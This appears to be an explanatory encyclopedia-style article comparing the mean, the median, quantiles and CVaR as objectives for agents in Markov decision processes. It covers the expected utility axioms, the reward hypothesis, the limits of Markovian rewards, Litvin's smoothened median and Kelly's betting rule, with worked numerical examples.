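# Optimising the mean, the median or another statistic of an agent's random trajectory

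## A random run, its quality measure and the statistic that is optimised

In decision theory and in reinforcement learning (training a system by trial and error to increase a numerical reward), an objective is a rule for ranking the ways an agent could act. When every action has a certain result, the better way of acting is the one with the better result. Usually, though, the results depend partly on chance. A delivery robot that follows the same instructions every morning will arrive early on some days and get stuck on others, so comparing two sets of instructions means comparing two distributions of possible results.

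The standard way to compare spreads of results is by their averages. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, the basic slogan of the classical theory is to choose the act with the highest expected utility, where "expected" means averaged according to probability. One could instead compare medians, averages over the worst tenth of cases, or averages less a penalty for variability. An agent may act quite differently depending on which rule it follows.

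### The model

The usual model of such an agent is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states, a set of actions and, for each state and action, a probability distribution over the next state and the reward, which is a single number. "Markov" means that the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. In *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes* (Marthe, Garivier and Vernade, 2023), the process stops after a finite number of steps, called the horizon. In *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026), the process runs for ever, and a reward that arrives after t steps is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is below 1. This keeps the total finite.

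A policy π is the agent's rule for choosing actions. In general, it may be randomised and may depend on the whole history so far. A Markov policy depends only on the current state.

An agent that follows a policy generates a trajectory, or run: the sequence τ = (s₀, a₀, r₁, s₁, a₁, r₂, …) of states, actions and rewards. The policy and the environment together determine how probable each trajectory is. With hₜ for the history at step t, the probability is a product in which the agent's choices alternate with the environment's responses:

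P(τ | π) = π(a₀ | h₀) · p(r₁, s₁ | s₀, a₀) · π(a₁ | h₁) · p(r₂, s₂ | s₁, a₁) · …

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) gives a similar product without the Markov restriction, so the next observation may depend on everything that came before. A policy therefore fixes a distribution over runs even when the environment is not an MDP. The MDP assumption matters later, for computing the best policy.

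The quality measure is a function G that gives each completed trajectory a number. G is usually the return, the sum of the rewards along the run, often with discounting, but other choices are possible. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a coding agent whose outcome is a trajectory of prompts, incoming data and logs, and whose reward might be the number of unit tests that the code passes. Since the run is random, G is a random number, and its probability distribution under a policy is the return distribution. This distribution keeps only the score of each run, so if G counts only passed unit tests, two runs with the same count are equivalent, even if the agent deleted a backup in one of them.

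A statistic K turns the return distribution into one number, and the agent looks for the policy that maximises that number. Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025) state the problem in this general form in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, where ordinary reinforcement learning is the case in which K is the mean. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Smoothed Quantile Objectives* (2026) points out that methods that learn the full return distribution typically still optimise its mean.

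The designer therefore makes two choices, the quality measure G and the statistic K, which are easy to confuse. If an agent is reckless, the cause may be that G penalises damage too little, or that K gives too little weight to the runs in which damage occurs.

### One run, an average over runs, and a statistic of the distribution

People use "how well the agent did" for several quantities. *Going beyond average for reinforcement learning* (Gendron-Bellemare, Dabney and Munos) gives an example that helps to distinguish them. A commuter's train takes 15 minutes on four days out of five. On the fifth day it breaks down and the journey takes 30 minutes. The mean is 18 minutes, a journey time she never experiences.

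If the train breaks down on Tuesday, the realised outcome is 30 minutes, the value of G in the one run that occurs. The mean of 18 minutes comes from assigning a value to every possible run and then averaging. Each run contributes its probability times its value to the mean, regardless of the other runs. If a journey with a breakdown took 60 minutes instead of 30, the mean would rise from 18 to 24, but the median would stay at 15. The median is a statistic of the distribution as a whole, and a single run affects it only by falling on one side of the middle or the other.

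Averaging can express objectives other than the mean of G, because the designer can transform G before taking the mean. The mean of u(G), for some function u, is called an expected utility. Ávila Pires and colleagues list several examples, including the probability that the return exceeds a threshold, which is the mean of a function that equals 1 above the threshold and 0 elsewhere.

The realised outcome is what affects the agent or its owner, and it can be judged afterwards, but it cannot serve as the objective because the agent cannot choose it beforehand. In the model of Marklund and colleagues, the choice of policy determines a distribution over outcomes, and chance then draws the outcome from that distribution. Choosing the policy whose run will turn out best would require knowing the draw in advance. If the agent had any such knowledge, that knowledge would already be part of the history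 on which the policy depends, and the distribution would be different.

Bowling and colleagues therefore consider preferences over histories sufficient only in deterministic settings. When the environment or the agent's behaviour is random, they define a goal as a preference relation between distributions over histories, and they rank each policy by the distribution it induces. To allow for endless runs, they prefer one policy to another if its distribution is better at every history length beyond some point. Any objective that an agent can use under uncertainty has to rank distributions, but the choice of ranking remains open.

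### The statistics

The mean, E[G], is the sum of each possible value of G multiplied by its probability. The variance, E[(G − E[G])²], is the mean squared distance from the mean, and measures spread both above and below it.

The quantile at level q is the smallest number x for which G is at most x with probability at least q. The median is the quantile at level 0.5. In finance, the quantile is called value at risk (VaR).

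Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average of G over its worst fraction α of cases. When G has only a few possible values, that fraction may end partway through the probability of one of them. *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization* (Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev, 2008) counts only the part of that value's probability that falls within the fraction. With six equally likely scenarios, for example, the worst five-twelfths of probability covers two and a half scenarios. The two worst count in full and the third worst counts by half, so their weights in the average are 2/5, 2/5 and 1/5. The tutorial treats G as a loss, so the bad tail is at the top, and labels CVaR by a confidence level. The CVaR of losses at confidence 0.9 is the negative of the CVaR of the corresponding gains at α = 0.1.

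The mean is the average of all the quantiles of G, from level 0 to level 1. The median is the quantile at level 1/2, and CVaR is the average of the quantiles from level 0 to level α. At α = 1 CVaR equals the mean, and as α shrinks towards 0 it approaches the worst case. Marthe and colleagues classify CVaR as a "distorted mean", an average that gives some quantiles more weight than others.

### Three policies

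Suppose a run ends after the agent's first action, and the agent has three policies to choose from. Safe always gives a reward of 10. Long shot gives 30 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise. Hidden loss gives 11 with probability 0.9 and −50 otherwise.

| Policy | Mean | Median | Variance | CVaR at α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Long shot | 12 | 0 | 216 | 0 |
| Hidden loss | 4.9 | 11 | 334.9 | −50 |

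The means are 0.4 × 30 = 12 and 0.9 × 11 − 0.1 × 50 = 4.9. For a bet that pays v with probability p and otherwise nothing, *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs* (2026) derives a variance of v²p(1 − p) and a CVaR equal to the larger of 0 and v(1 − (1 − p)/α). With v = 30 and p = 0.4, the variance is 216 and the CVaR is 0. Hidden loss is a bet of the same form with v = 61 and p = 0.9, minus a fixed 50. At α = 0.1, its worst tenth of cases are exactly those in which the agent loses 50.

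An agent that maximises the mean picks the long shot. One that maximises the median picks the hidden loss, which has the lowest mean, the largest variance and by far the worst tail. An agent that maximises CVaR at α = 0.1 picks safe. A few lucky runs can inflate the mean, and the agent that maximises the median is not swayed by such an improbable prize. But it disregards an improbable disaster in the same way, so optimising the median is not a form of caution.

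If the rare loss is 5,000 instead of 50, the mean of the hidden loss drops to −490.1 and its CVaR to −5,000, but its median is still 11, so the agent that maximises the median still chooses it. Sarykalin and colleagues make the same point about value at risk in finance. The seller of a "naked" option (one without any offsetting position) accepts a very small chance of an extremely high loss, and the quantile may not reflect it. They add that this insensitivity can be an advantage, because estimates of a quantile are statistically more stable than estimates of CVaR, and when the model of the tail is poor it may be better to leave the tail out than to rely on invented numbers. That seems a reasonable defence when data are scarce, but it doesn't apply to the hidden loss, because the agent knows the probabilities exactly.

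The best policy under a quantile depends on the quantile's level. At any level up to 0.1, the quantile of the hidden loss is −50 and safe is the best policy. Just above 0.1 the quantile jumps to 11, and the hidden loss is best from there up to 0.6. Above 0.6 the long shot is best, with a quantile of 30. A quantile is therefore cautious about the bad event only if its level is no higher than the event's probability, and a designer who does not know that probability cannot be sure of having set the level low enough. CVaR does not jump in this way. At α = 0.2, half of the tail of the hidden loss consists of the payoff of 11, and the CVaR is −19.5. Safe remains the best policy under CVaR until α reaches 0.9, where the long shot equals it, and the hidden loss is never best.

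The hidden loss also shows that maximising the median is not equivalent to maximising any expected utility. An agent that maximises the median is indifferent between the hidden loss and a certain payment of 11. If it were maximising the mean of u(G), that indifference would require 0.9 u(11) + 0.1 u(−50) = u(11), so u(−50) = u(11). The agent would then be indifferent between a certain loss of 50 and a certain gain of 11, but an agent that maximises the median prefers the gain. Caution, however, is easy to express through u. If payoffs above 10 add no benefit, so that u(x) is the smaller of x and 10, safe scores 10 and each of the other two policies scores 4.

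Another criterion based on probabilities is how often each policy gets the highest payoff when all three run side by side with independent chances. The hidden loss does best whenever it yields 11 and the long shot fails, which happens 54% of the time. The long shot does best 40% of the time, and safe 6%. Someone who wanted to choose the best-performing policy as often as possible would therefore pick the hidden loss. This criterion requires the joint distribution of the three payoffs, and it ignores how badly the agent does when its choice is not the best.

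Variance cannot serve as an objective alone, since a certain loss of 100 has zero variance. A common compromise is the mean minus λ times the variance, which Poupart (2025) lists among the risk-sensitive objectives in *Lecture 9*. An agent that maximises it picks the long shot if λ is below 1/108 and safe if λ is larger. But the penalty applies to good surprises as well as bad ones. At λ = 0.1 the long shot scores 12 − 21.6 = −9.6, which is lower than the score of 0 for a certain return of 0, although the long shot never returns less than 0. Sarykalin and colleagues note that the mean combined with a multiple of the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) can likewise rank one prospect below another that is never better.

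*On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) correctly makes the usual criticism of the mean, that a policy with the best expected return may still lead to catastrophe on some trajectories. If the hidden loss usually returned 20 instead of 11, its mean would be 13, and an agent that maximises the mean would choose it despite the one in ten chance of losing 50. But the mean depends on the size of the loss, so a large enough loss will always outweigh the gains. How much of this risk an agent should accept may also depend on whether it acts once or many thousands of times.

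The mean is appealing partly because it simplifies computation. The mean of a sum is the sum of the means, so an agent can plan one step at a time. Quantiles are not additive, as Xia and Pan (2025) stress in *Markov Decision Processes with Value-at-Risk Criterion*. For example, the total from two independent long shots in succession has a mean of 24, twice the mean of one, but a median of 30, although each has a median of 0.

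## The mean as the standard objective and the median as a rival, from 1944

Decision theorists usually defend the mean with a theorem rather than by its ease of computation. The theorem comes from *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), by the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. It derives averaging from four conditions on an agent's preferences, two of which the median violates.

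### The expected utility axioms

The theorem starts from preferences between distributions, with no numbers attached to the outcomes. Bowling and colleagues state it for distributions over runs. If A and C are two such distributions, the mixture pA + (1 − p)C yields a run from A with probability p and a run from C otherwise. A is "at least as good as" B if the agent prefers A or is indifferent. The axioms are:

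- Completeness. For any A and B, A is at least as good as B, or B is at least as good as A, or both.
- Transitivity. If A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence. A is at least as good as B exactly when pA + (1 − p)C is at least as good as pB + (1 − p)C, for every C and every p strictly between 0 and 1.
- Continuity. If A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then for some p the agent is indifferent between B and pA + (1 − p)C.

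Bowling and colleagues illustrate the independence axiom with two coins. Suppose someone prefers an apple to a banana. The first coin yields the apple on heads and chocolate on tails, and the second yields the banana on heads and chocolate on tails. Both coins have the same weighting. Independence requires the person to prefer the first coin, whatever that weighting is. They add that the axiom historically seemed unlikely and made people sceptical of the theorem.

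An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms exactly when some function u assigns each run a number and the agent ranks distributions by the mean of u. The function is unique up to multiplying it by a positive constant and adding any constant.

The proof is easiest to follow when there is a best run and a worst run. By continuity, each run h is exactly as good as a gamble that gives the best run with some probability, u(h), and the worst run otherwise. By independence, the agent can replace every run in a distribution with its equivalent gamble without making the distribution better or worse. This leaves a single gamble between the best and the worst run. The probability of getting the best run is the sum of P(h)·u(h) over all runs, which is the mean of u, and the agent wants that probability to be as high as possible.

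This supports maximising the mean of u, which need not be the mean of G. Suppose a safe policy always returns 10, and a long shot returns 30 with probability 0.4 and otherwise 0. Set u(0) = 0 and u(30) = 1. If the agent is indifferent between a sure 10 and an even chance of 30 or 0, then u(10) = 0.5. The safe policy has a mean utility of 0.5 and the long shot 0.4, so the agent picks the safe policy, although the long shot has the higher mean return. Maximising the mean of G amounts to setting u(10) = 1/3, which the axioms don't require. It assumes in addition that each extra unit of return is worth as much as the one before.

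The mean may also have become standard for less principled reasons. Abraham Wald's 1950 theory scores a statistical procedure by its mean loss across possible samples, and the field has used only the mean ever since. In *Statistical Decision Theory Respecting Stochastic Dominance*, Manski and Tetenov (2023) conjecture that this may be because statisticians of the mid-twentieth century habitually summarised a distribution by its mean. The axioms may also have contributed, since many readers took them as a reason to prefer expected utility to any other criterion. Manski and Tetenov see no compelling reason to focus on the mean alone.

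### From a utility to a sum of rewards

Reinforcement learning is more restrictive than expected utility, because its agents maximise the mean of a sum. The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed in 2004 that all goals and purposes nevertheless amount to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal, a claim researchers call the reward hypothesis.

Bowling and colleagues show that the four axioms alone imply one version of the hypothesis. In this version, the reward for a transition (one observation and one action) is the utility it adds to the history so far, so the rewards along a run sum to the utility of the whole run. But this reward depends on the whole history, so an agent or designer with limited memory may be unable to compute it. The usual reward is Markovian, meaning it depends only on the latest transition.

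For a Markovian reward they need a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. Write tA for the distribution A with the transition t placed in front of every run. The axiom requires a number γ(t) between 0 and 1 for each transition, such that for all A and B the agent is indifferent between two mixtures. One gives tA with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)) and B otherwise. The other gives tB with that same probability and A otherwise. In terms of utility, the indifference means that

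u(tA) + γ(t)·u(B) = u(tB) + γ(t)·u(A),

and therefore

u(tA) − u(tB) = γ(t)·[u(A) − u(B)].

So a shared first transition may shrink the difference between two continuations, but it cannot reverse it. Now let B be the empty history, with utility 0, and write r(t) for the utility of t alone. The equation becomes

u(tA) = r(t) + γ(t)·u(A).

Applying this repeatedly along a run gives a sum of rewards in which each reward is multiplied by the discounts of all earlier transitions. This sum is the ordinary discounted return if γ is a constant below 1, and the plain total if γ is always 1. Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences have this form exactly when they satisfy all five axioms.

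The fifth axiom excludes some reasonable goals. Consider an agent that maximises the mean of √G, a common model of risk aversion. It prefers the safe policy to the long shot, by 3.16 to 2.19. If both policies start with a transition that gives a reward of 100, the order reverses, because the agent is less averse to the gamble when it already has a large reward. The safe policy then scores √110 ≈ 10.49, and the long shot scores 0.4·√130 + 0.6·√100 ≈ 10.56. This agent satisfies the four original axioms, so it is rational by von Neumann and Morgenstern's standard, but it violates the fifth.

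Some goals unrelated to risk also violate it. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) shows that for some combinations of task and environment no Markovian reward captures the task, and gives efficient algorithms for deciding whether one exists. Bowling and colleagues discuss one of its examples, in which the agent should take a different action in each of two states. The right action in the second state depends on the action taken in the first, so changing the first transition reverses the ranking of the continuations.

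*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that accepting the reward hypothesis means rejecting goals that are incomparable or incommensurable. Completeness excludes incomparable goals, because the agent must rank any two prospects or be indifferent between them. Continuity excludes giving one goal strict priority over another, because it requires that the agent be indifferent between a middle-ranked outcome and some gamble between a better and a worse one. Suppose no gain in speed can make up for any loss of safety, and compare a safe, slow run with a gamble between a safe, fast run and an unsafe one. The gamble is worse if there is any chance of the unsafe run and better if there is none, so no probability makes the agent indifferent.

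### Risk aversion that no Markovian reward expresses

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, investigate whether a carefully designed reward can make an ordinary agent cautious. In expected utility theory, caution comes from applying a concave function f to the outcome, meaning one whose slope falls as the outcome grows. They therefore ask whether, given a Markovian reward with return G₁, there is another Markovian reward whose return is f(G₁).

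They conclude that only straight-line functions work. If the discount factor is at least 0.5 and two Markovian rewards rank all conceivable trajectories in the same order, then one return is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. So no Markovian reward has a return equal to the exponential, power, logarithmic or quadratic utility of another reward's non-trivial return. These utilities are the standard functions for modelling risk aversion.

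Suppose there is no discounting and an action gives a reward of 4 every time the agent takes it in a certain state. If the agent values √G, the first reward is worth 2 and the second adds only √8 − √4 ≈ 0.83. A Markovian reward must be the same both times, because it depends on the state and action and not on the rewards the agent has already received. Skalse and Abate give the related intuition that a Markovian reward always has an optimal policy that depends only on the present state, whereas a risk-averse agent may want to accept or refuse a gamble depending on its past gains.

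Skalse and Abate state several limits to the theorem. It covers all conceivable trajectories, including those that a given environment makes impossible. In a tree-shaped environment, where the agent never returns to an earlier state before the run is over, the state records the past, so a Markovian reward can express any transformation of G. But the designer would need detailed knowledge of the environment to construct that reward, and it would not produce the same behaviour in other environments. They also define a task as a ranking of all policies. If the aim is only to make one policy optimal, a Markovian reward can do so for any deterministic policy that depends only on the present state. They defend the stronger definition by arguing that training rarely finds the optimal policy in a complex environment, so the ranking of imperfect policies matters.

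These results limit Markovian rewards but not expected utility. If a designer adds the reward accumulated so far to the state and makes each step's reward the increase in f(G), the agent will maximise the mean of f(G). But no reward function, with or without memory, can make ranking policies by the mean match ranking them by the median, because the median ranks the hidden loss and a sure 11 equally, which rules out every expected utility.

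### The case for quantiles

The economist Charles Manski introduced quantile maximisation as a decision rule in 1988. According to *Spectral Aggregation of Quantile Preferences* (2026), in 2009 Chambers gave axioms for quantiles as functions of a distribution, and in 2010 Rostek gave axioms for the preferences of an agent that maximises a quantile. *Implicit quantile preferences of the Fed and the Taylor rule* (2025) reports that de Castro and Galvao axiomatised both the one-off and the sequential case in 2022.

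*A Smoothed GMM for Dynamic Quantile Preferences Estimation* (2026) defines quantile preferences by replacing the mean in the expected utility formula with a quantile. The agent weakly prefers X to Y if the τ-quantile of U(X) is at least as high as that of U(Y). The choice of U matters much less here than the choice of u does in expected utility. If φ is continuous and increasing, then φ(G) ≤ φ(x) exactly when G ≤ x, so the median of φ(G) is φ applied to the median of G. Rescaling by φ therefore changes the medians but not their order.

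Suppose a person grades each run of an agent as bad, good or excellent. A steady policy always produces a good run, while an erratic policy produces a bad run with probability 0.6 and an excellent one with probability 0.4. To compute a policy's mean grade, one has to assign each grade a number.

| Coding of bad, good, excellent | Mean, steady | Mean, erratic | Median, steady | Median, erratic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
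| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 1.8 | 2 (good) | 1 (bad) |
| 1, 2, 10 | 2 | 4.6 | 2 (good) | 1 (bad) |

Both codings keep the order of the grades, but the steady policy has the better mean under one and the erratic policy does under the other. The steady policy has the better median under any coding that keeps the order. An ordinal quality measure, one that only ranks the runs, is therefore enough to compare policies by their medians.

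This matters in practice because the numbers are often unavailable. Gilbert and Weng (2016), in *Quantile Reinforcement Learning*, note that people generally give feedback to an agent in words like "excellent" or "bad", and that getting an expert to state a full reward function is burdensome. They call the median the ordinal counterpart of the mean. If a policy reaches the worst, middle and best of three outcomes with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, both the worst and the middle outcome qualify as the median. With numbers one could take the midpoint, but grades have no midpoint, so Gilbert and Weng define a lower and an upper median and optimise either. Defining a quantile as the smallest value whose cumulative probability reaches the required level gives the lower median.

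Quantiles are also close to being the only rules with this property. Suppose a rule K assigns a number to each distribution of G, and that applying any continuous increasing function φ to G also applies φ to K's value. Suppose also that K never falls when probability moves to better outcomes. Consider a run that returns 0 or 1. K cannot equal 0.5, because some rescaling moves 0.5 to 0.6 but leaves 0 and 1, and hence the distribution, unchanged, so K would have to equal both 0.5 and 0.6. The same argument excludes every value except 0 and 1. As the probability of 1 rises, K can therefore change only by switching from 0 to 1 at some threshold, and rescaling shows that the threshold is the same for every other pair of values. It also applies to runs with more possible values, as comparing their distributions with two-valued ones just above and just below them shows. Ties aside, K is the quantile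 at the level of one minus the threshold, or the minimum if the threshold is 1 and the maximum if it is 0.

Quantile preferences express the attitude to risk through the level τ, whereas expected utility expresses it through the curvature of the utility function. *A Smoothed GMM for Dynamic Quantile Preferences Estimation* lists the ability to separate tastes from beliefs as an advantage of quantiles. Gilbert, Weng and Xu (2016), in *Optimizing Quantiles in Preference-based Markov Decision Processes*, similarly value quantiles for requiring no common scale for preferences and uncertainty. To construct such a scale, as in the proof of the expected utility theorem, the agent has to say what probability of the best run would make up for the risk of the worst.

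Quantiles also exist when the mean does not. A run that returns 2ᵏ with probability 2⁻ᵏ, for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, has a median of 2 but an infinite mean, because every k contributes 1 to the sum.

Manski and Tetenov propose a weaker standard than the four axioms, respect for stochastic dominance. One distribution of returns dominates another if it is at least as likely to exceed every threshold and more likely to exceed some threshold. They cite two theorems that give equivalent conditions. The first is that the mean of every increasing function of the return is at least as high, and the second is that every quantile is at least as high, with a strict difference somewhere in each case. Quantiles and the means of increasing utilities therefore both meet the standard, and a penalty on variance does not. A single quantile meets it only weakly, however. A sure 11 dominates the hidden loss,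 but the two have the same median. An agent that maximises the median never strictly prefers a dominated policy, but it may choose one in a tie.

### How the median breaks independence

Suppose the risky policy returns 10 with probability 0.7 and otherwise 0, and the safer one always returns 5. An agent that maximises the median chooses the risky policy. Now suppose that, under either policy, an event outside the agent's control, such as a cancelled order, has a 0.4 chance of replacing the return with 0. The risky policy then returns 10 with probability 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42.

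| | Risky | Sure 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 10 | 5 |
| Median with a 0.4 chance of replacement by 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Mean | 7 | 5 |
| Mean with a 0.4 chance of replacement by 0 | 4.2 | 3 |

The agent now prefers the sure 5, although the cancellation is equally likely under both policies and has the same result. This violates independence, with p = 0.6 and C a sure return of 0. Maximising the mean never violates independence, because the mean of a mixture is p times the mean of one part plus 1 − p times the mean of the other. Mixing the same C into two policies therefore multiplies the difference between their means by p and preserves its sign.

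The median also violates continuity. Any mixture of a sure 10 and a sure 0 has a median of 10 or 0, so the agent is never indifferent between such a mixture and a sure 5.

The reversal looks less arbitrary given that the median is the highest return the agent can reach or exceed with probability above one half. When the order might be cancelled, the risky policy no longer returns 10 with that probability, whereas the other policy still returns 5 with probability 0.6. An agent that wants a return it is more likely than not to reach therefore has a reason to switch. But that reason depends on the whole distribution, including the branch in which the agent's choice makes no difference. If the agent learns before choosing that the order stands, it will go back to the risky policy, which is why planning one step at a time fails for the median.

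Other common objectives also violate independence. Bowling and colleagues show this for goals that maximise one average while keeping another above a limit. For example, a delivery plan might need to save as much time as possible without its average safety margin being negative. Plan A saves nothing and has a margin of 0. Plan B saves 10 minutes but has a margin of −1, which violates the constraint, so A is better. Plan C saves nothing and has a margin of 2. If A and B are each mixed equally with C, both mixtures satisfy the constraint, and the one with B is better because it saves 5 minutes on average. A designer who accepts this kind of constraint can hardly reject the median merely because it violates independence.

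### Losing to another policy almost every time

The independence example counts against the median. Litvin (2023) argues against the mean in *Alternatiiv keskväärtuse maksimeerimisele* ("An alternative to expected reward maximization"), a bachelor's thesis at the University of Tartu. For every probability p below 1 and every margin c, there is a decision problem in which some other policy beats the mean-optimal policy by more than c with probability greater than p.

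A one-step problem is enough to show this. Let p = 0.99 and c = 1,000. One policy returns 1,001 for certain. The other returns 200,400 with probability 0.005 and otherwise 0. The second policy is mean-optimal, with a mean of 1,002, but it returns 1,001 less than the first in 99.5% of runs. For general p and c, the certain return is c + 1, and the second policy's nonzero return has probability (1 − p)/2 and is large enough to make that policy's mean c + 2.

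Litvin's own construction is more elaborate, because the rival policy also has to beat an agent that maximises the mean of the logarithm of each reward. It begins with repeated favourable bets, in which the mean-optimal agent stakes everything each time and almost always ends up with nothing. The agent then repeatedly chooses between a spoonful of vanilla ice cream, worth 3, and a coin flip between chocolate, worth 1, and strawberry, worth 6. The flip has a mean of 3.5, but its mean logarithm is 0.896, against 1.099 for vanilla, so the logarithmic agent never flips. Over 100 choices it collects 300, and an agent that always flips collects more about 97% of the time. Taking the logarithm of each reward separately makes the agent refuse small gambles that together would almost certainly raise its total. An agent that maximised the mean logarithm of the total would behave differently, but Skalse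 and Abate's theorem shows that no Markovian reward can express that objective in general.

Litvin's theorem covers prudent choices as well as reckless ones. Suppose a policy gains 1,001 with probability 0.995 and otherwise loses ten million. The mean-optimal agent refuses it in favour of a certain 0, and so ends up 1,001 worse off in 99.5% of runs. Most people would call the refusal sensible. Any agent that lets a rare but very large outcome decide its choice will usually do worse than one that ignores it, and this includes every agent with an unbounded increasing utility. The theorem therefore describes the effect of averaging well, but it counts against the mean only for someone who already thinks that rare outcomes should not decide the choice.

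An agent that maximises the median cannot be beaten in this way. Let Y be its return, with median m, and let Z be the return of another policy in an independent run. Suppose Z exceeds Y with probability greater than 3/4. Then the probability that Z is at most m and Y is at least m is less than 1/4, because Z does not exceed Y in any such case. Since Y is at least m with probability at least 1/2, independently of Z, the probability that Z is at most m is less than 1/2. Z therefore has a median above m, which contradicts the choice of Y.

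Litvin nevertheless rejects the plain median, because of the following bet. It pays a million euros with probability 0.49 and loses one cent with probability 0.51. The median of the bet is minus one cent, so the agent declines. Litvin's remedy is to add random noise M to the return before taking the median:

S[G] = median of (G + M), where M has a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.

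Litvin calls this the smoothened median. The user sets σ to the size above which rewards feel large. With σ equal to one euro, the noise is usually much larger than the one-cent loss, and the noisy return of the bet is positive with probability 0.51 × 0.496 + 0.49 ≈ 0.743. The smoothened median is therefore above 0, and the agent accepts. Litvin proves that the smoothened median always exists and is unique, and that adding a constant to the return adds the same constant to it. He also proves that if a policy maximises it, no other policy can beat that policy by a fixed margin with probability arbitrarily close to 1. The smoothened median is close to the median when σ is small and close to the mean when σ is large. The thesis leaves open how to compute the best policy.

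Smoothening fixes the median's problems only slightly. At σ = 1, the smoothened median of the bet is about 2.05 euros, so the agent would give up a 0.49 chance of a million for a certain three euros. It would also decline the bet if the possible loss were three euros instead of one cent. Rare disasters still have almost no effect. The policy with the hidden loss has a smoothened median of about 11 − 0.14σ, which stays above the safe policy's 10 until σ reaches about 7, even if the loss is a hundred times larger. The smoothened median also loses the median's main attraction, that it needs only an ordinal scale, because σ is an amount of reward.

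### The worse half of the runs

The most common objection to the median is that it doesn't reflect how bad the worse half of the runs is. The hidden loss is an example. The million-euro bet shows that the median also doesn't reflect how good the better half is.

Defenders of the median can reply that an ordinal scale ranks outcomes without measuring how bad they are. If all one knows is that a crash is worse than a late arrival, one can code the crash as −1 or as −1,000,000, and any rule whose result changes with the code depends on an arbitrary choice. This is a good reply to the objection that the median ignores how bad a crash is, but it doesn't answer the objection that the median can ignore how likely a crash is. Suppose one policy arrives on time in 51% of runs and crashes in the other 49%, and another always arrives late. The first policy has the better median, although the order of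 the three outcomes and their probabilities are enough to show the danger.

The natural remedy is to use a lower quantile. At level 0.1, the policy that crashes is scored as a crash, so the late policy ranks higher, and the quality measure can still be ordinal. Gilbert and colleagues report that firms use quantiles in this way. A service provider generally wants nearly all of its customers to be satisfied, not just the average one, and Amazon has reported optimising the 99.9% quantile for its cloud services. However, as with the hidden loss, an event too rare to reach the chosen quantile has no effect.

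Gilbert and colleagues also claim that preferences between policies are more robust under a quantile than under the mean. That is true of errors in the size of extreme returns, which seldom change a quantile, but a small error in probability can change a quantile a lot. For example, a policy that returns 10 with probability 0.51 and otherwise 0 has a median of 10. If the true probability is 0.49, the median is 0, while the mean falls only from 5.1 to 4.9. A designer who trusts the ranking of outcomes more than their sizes gains from using the median, but only if the cumulative probabilities near 0.5 are accurate.

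A quantile describes a distribution at only one point. *Spectral Aggregation of Quantile Preferences* concludes from this that if the members of a group maximise quantiles at different levels, combining their preferences into one quantile can produce a dictatorship, in which a single member's level decides. The alternative is a weighted average over many quantiles, like the spectral risk measures used in finance. Unlike a single quantile, this average responds to the size of a disaster. But it requires returns whose differences are meaningful, so ordered grades are no longer enough, and the designer again has to state how much worse a crash is than a late arrival.

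## The average run and the typical run under repeated multiplication, from 1956

Repetition can bring the mean and the median together. Suppose the agent has to stick with one policy for several rounds and adds up the returns. The hidden loss again returns 11 with probability 0.9 and −50 otherwise, while the safe policy returns 10 a round. For up to six rounds, more than half of all runs avoid the −50, so the hidden loss has the higher median total. At seven rounds only 48% of runs avoid it, and the median total is 16, against 70 for the safe policy. Over many rounds, by the law of large numbers, the average return per round comes close to the mean of 4.9 in almost every run, so the median of that average does too.

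This happens because the returns add up. If each round multiplies what the agent already has, repetition drives the mean and the median apart.

### A bet that grows on average and shrinks in most runs

Suppose an agent stakes all its wealth on a fair coin in every round. Heads multiplies its wealth by 1.5 and tails by 0.6. The average factor is 1.05, so mean wealth grows by 5% a round and reaches 1.05¹⁰⁰ ≈ 131 times the starting wealth after 100 rounds. But one head and one tail multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. The median run has 50 of each and ends with 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005 of the starting wealth.

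A run needs at least 56 heads to end ahead, and only 14% of runs have that many. About 1% have the 62 heads needed to reach the mean, and these runs contribute about 98% of it. A run's contribution to the mean is its probability times its final wealth. Each head multiplies that wealth by 1.5 and each tail by 0.6, so the contributions are distributed as if the coin landed heads with probability 5/7, and most of the mean comes from runs with around 71 heads. With exactly 71 heads, the agent ends up with 1.2 million times its stake. Only about one run in 62,000 has 71 heads or more, but these runs contribute over half of the mean.

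After 1,000 rounds the mean depends on runs with about 714 heads, whose probability is below 10⁻⁴⁰. No simulation would ever produce one.

### Kelly's rule

In *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, Kelly (1956) considered a gambler who receives tips over an unreliable wire. Each tip is right with probability q and wrong with probability p = 1 − q, and the gambler can bet on it at even money. Betting everything each time maximises mean wealth, which after N bets is (2q)ᴺ times the starting capital. But one wrong tip ruins him, so he almost surely ends up with nothing, like the mean-optimal agent in Litvin's repeated bets.

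Suppose he stakes a fixed fraction ℓ of his capital instead. After W wins and L losses his capital is

V_N = (1 + ℓ)ᵂ (1 − ℓ)ᴸ V₀.

Take the logarithm and divide by N. As N grows, the share of wins approaches q, so with probability one the growth rate approaches

G = q log(1 + ℓ) + p log(1 − ℓ).

Setting the derivative to zero gives ℓ = q − p. If the tips are right 60% of the time, the gambler should stake 20% of his capital, which then grows by about 2% per bet. With logarithms to base 2, the maximum of G equals Shannon's rate of transmission over the wire, the result Kelly was after.

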